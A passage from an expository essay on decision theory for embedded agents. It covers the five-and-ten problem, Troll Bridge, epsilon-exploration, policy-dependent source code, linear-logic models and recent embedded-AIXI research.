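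One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that can only cross by proving its own consistency has good reason to worry if it finds itself crossing. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player evaluating a move should work out what it does to the position. She can't know that the move is mad until she has done this, so she shouldn't reject it on the grounds that she would have to be mad to play it and would therefore play the rest of the game badly.

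Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, with inconsistency in place of the lesion. A causal agent treats the two cases alike. Let ε be its probability that arithmetic is inconsistent. This isn't an effect of crossing, so it stays fixed:

EU(do(cross)) = 10(1 − ε) − 10ε = 10 − 20ε

The agent crosses unless it assigns inconsistency a probability of at least one half, so forcing the action does better here than the method meant to replace it. An FDT agent would also cross, as long as its graph had no arrow from its output to the consistency of arithmetic.

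Proof-based agents need the chicken rule, or a search order that does the same job, because spurious proofs can otherwise mislead them in a problem as simple as the two bills. But agents with this safeguard fail at Troll Bridge.

### Trying each act at random

An agent that has never taken the $10 could try it. Under *epsilon-exploration*, an agent takes each act at random with some small probability ε, and otherwise does what looks best. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that this solves the repeated five-and-ten problem. The trader that bets pessimistically about the $10 now loses money whenever the agent takes it, which corrects the prices. The agent learns to take the $10 except when it explores. If it takes the $5 at random 1% of the time, it averages $9.95 a round. Exploring at random could be disastrous, though, if one of the agent's options were much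 worse than taking $5.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant explain that otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and fail to apply what it learns to its ordinary choices. They suggest that an agent that is too sure of its next action should take a different one, which is a gentler form of the chicken rule.

But the agent learns from exploration what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, and taking the same action predictably may have different results. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. She may not foresee a rare random theft, or may not think it worth punishing.

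Suppose the job pays $100 a day and there is $500 to steal. On the rare days when the agent steals at random, it collects $600, so it learns that stealing is worth $500 more than honesty. That is accurate for random thefts, but if the agent starts stealing routinely, the interviewer sees this in its code and doesn't hire it, so it gets nothing.

The same thing happens against an opponent who tries to imitate the agent. Garrabrant considers an agent that starts by cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its occasional random defections are uncorrelated with the opponent's predictions, so with the payoffs used earlier it gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, and it learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1. Even then, the agent sees no link between its own move and the opponent's.

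A repeated version of the bonus example follows the same pattern. While the predictor expects the agent to take the $5, the agent gets $25 for doing so and $30 when it takes the $10 at random. The agent switches to the $10, the bonus disappears, and the agent ends up with $10 a round. In these cases, the agent learns through exploration to do what CDT recommends. Random acts work like interventions because the agent's usual reasons for acting don't influence them.

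If the predictor could foresee the random acts, the agent would lose the bonus whenever it randomly took the $10, so it would learn to take the $5 instead. Similarly, identical twins would learn to cooperate if they always explored at the same moments and in the same way, since they would see only matching moves. When a reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested using rare random choices in proofs, the reply was that all the copies would need correlated randomness, which isn't realistic in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the twins randomize independently, they see the outcomes worth 3 and 0 and learn to defect.

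### Supposing different code

Jessica Taylor, who objected that CDT imagines physically impossible events, has considered two ways to avoid imagining anything impossible.

The first is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from taking the $5 or the $10 and use the answers to choose. Afterwards, it knows that it took the $10, so every statement beginning "if I took the $5" is trivially true and useless. Proof-based UDT fits this view, and an agent using it takes the $10 in the plain problem and cooperates with its twin.

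Taylor saw that the value of an act then depends on who evaluates it, which is a drawback. An observer with a faster computer may already know what the agent will do, and then can't say whether the other option would have been better. The program hard-wired to return Low is an extreme case, because anyone who reads its code knows what it will return and so can't evaluate its choice.

Her second proposal is *policy-dependent source code*. Suppose a robot has read its code, A, and takes the $10. If it had taken the $5 instead, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have read B. The imagined situation contains no false mathematics, because A still returns 10 and B returns 5. It also breaks no law of physics, because the arm follows the robot's code.

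This removes the contradiction behind the spurious proof. A proof that code A returns 5 no longer lets the agent conclude that taking the $10 is impossible or pays nothing, because an agent that took the $10 wouldn't be running A. In the plain problem, the agent compares an agent whose code returns 5 with one whose code returns 10, and takes the $10.

For the twins, whether the agent cooperates depends on where the different code came from. Taylor accepts that if the robot had code B, its programmers must have written B, so the imagined change also changes the past. As in Barnett's theory, the agent therefore cooperates if the twins are copies of one file, but it may not if two teams independently wrote the same program. Barnett changes nothing earlier than the original code, whereas Taylor also allows changes to earlier random events or even to the initial conditions of the universe.

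The proposal doesn't specify which program B is. One commenter suggested using A with a single exception for the present situation. Taylor agreed that this was one option, but noted that adding special cases can be a "stupid" way to act, which a troll could punish.

### Demski's objection

Demski doubts that worlds where the agent has different code are a good guide to action. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times and has learned to go left, because going left has always paid $10 and going right has always paid $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that has the same experience but goes right anyway. The most likely world containing such an agent may differ from the real one in many other ways. For example, going right might pay $100 there, and the real agent would then go right because of a payment that doesn't exist in its own world.

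He describes how this could go on indefinitely. Imagine a series of programs with exceptions. The tenth goes right if at least ten rounds have passed and it has gone right in no more than a tenth of them, and otherwise goes left. Suppose that the worlds containing these programs vary a lot, and that the world containing the tenth happens to look extremely good. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, going right would mean that it is the tenth program, so it goes right. It then goes left until the exception applies again. It averages about $9.50 a round and never learns to do better, although it could get $10 every round by going left.

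Taylor replied that every approach requires imagining something odd. She argued that if an agent goes the wrong way, it is easier to believe that it isn't simply maximising its money than that maximising money leads to the wrong choice. She acknowledged a resemblance to the smoking lesion and to EDT, since the agent treats its act as a sign of what kind of agent it is. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected his objection to defeat it.

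The objection seems to me only partly right. It applies if B can be any program, but if B must be A with one exception, the rest of the world would stay as it is. But restricting B this way means choosing what to hold fixed, which critics of causal graphs hoped to avoid. Taylor now says the proposal works less well than she first thought. One of her concerns is that it needs a collection of possible universes, when the agent may live in a single deterministic one.

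### A choice the agent can spend only once

Taylor moved back towards nonrealism, though without much confidence, after modelling the two bills in *linear logic*. Ordinary logic lets you use a premise as many times as you like, but in linear logic, using a premise consumes it. For example, if a vending machine sells candy bars and gumballs for a dollar each, you can buy either one with a single dollar, but not both.

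In her model, the agent begins with a single "start" token. It can exchange the token for $5 or for $10:

start → end and $5

start → end and $10

Before it acts, the agent can construct a proof that leads to $5 or one that leads to $10, and it chooses the second. A single proof can't use both options because that would require two tokens. So both options are open while the agent plans, but the model never contains a world in which it takes both.

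Taking the $10 also gives the agent a record that it took the $10, which it can exchange for the fact that its program returns 10. It can't obtain that fact before choosing, so it has nothing to contradict while comparing the bills. This works only if the program has no fixed time limit. Otherwise the agent could run the program to the end before acting and then do the opposite.

With the twins, the agent has to use the fact "my program returns cooperate" twice, once for each player. Taylor therefore treats facts about what programs return as ordinary facts, which the agent can reuse. An agent that cooperates learns that its program returns "cooperate" and can apply this to its twin, so it can plan for the payoff of 2.

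If someone tells the agent in advance that its program returns 5, taking the $10 would give it a contradiction, from which it can derive any payoff, including a million dollars. An agent that looks for the highest guaranteed payoff would therefore take the $10, and the information would have been false. Taylor recognises this as essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution. A commenter asked what linear logic had added, since the protection against spurious proofs was already known. Taylor answered that linear logic avoids an infinite search for proofs, deals better with decisions that have several steps, and works for agents that don't know their code. However, an agent that doesn't know its code can't take account of copies of it, so it loses the reason to cooperate with its twin.

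### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work no longer assumes that the agent is certain of its own code, and instead has the agent learn about itself the way it learns about everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The original AIXI is separate from its environment, but their variant treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts.

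Wyeth and Hutter test this variant on an environment much like the two bills, in which the agent's payment in each round equals its action. A person would learn this rule quickly, but they prove that for some sequences of actions, the variant never reliably learns it. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct payments falls to zero. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never produce such a sequence by itself. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they form proper probabilities removes the failure in deterministic environments.

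Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a similar idea for worlds with several agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and updates them on its own actions as well as its observations. It evaluates actions with conditional probabilities, as in EDT. They chose this partly because it allows new forms of cooperation, and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent cooperates because its own cooperation would be evidence that its twin will cooperate too.

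To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent gives every possible action a probability above zero. They note that including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough. This makes the value of taking the $10 well defined, but not necessarily accurate. Suppose an agent gives 99% probability to a universe in which it always takes the $5 and receives $5. It gives the other 1% to a random universe, where it is equally likely to take either bill and, whichever it takes, equally likely to receive $0, $1, $5 or $10. If it takes the $10, it must be in the random universe, where it expects $4. If it takes the $5, it expects about $4.99. So it takes the $5, receives $5 and becomes even more confident in the first universe.

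A wider set of hypotheses would include universes where the agent sometimes takes the $10 and receives $10, and the result would depend on how much weight those hypotheses had. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions become accurate if the true universe is among their hypotheses. But in the true universe of the agent above, it always takes the $5, and its predictions about that universe are already correct.
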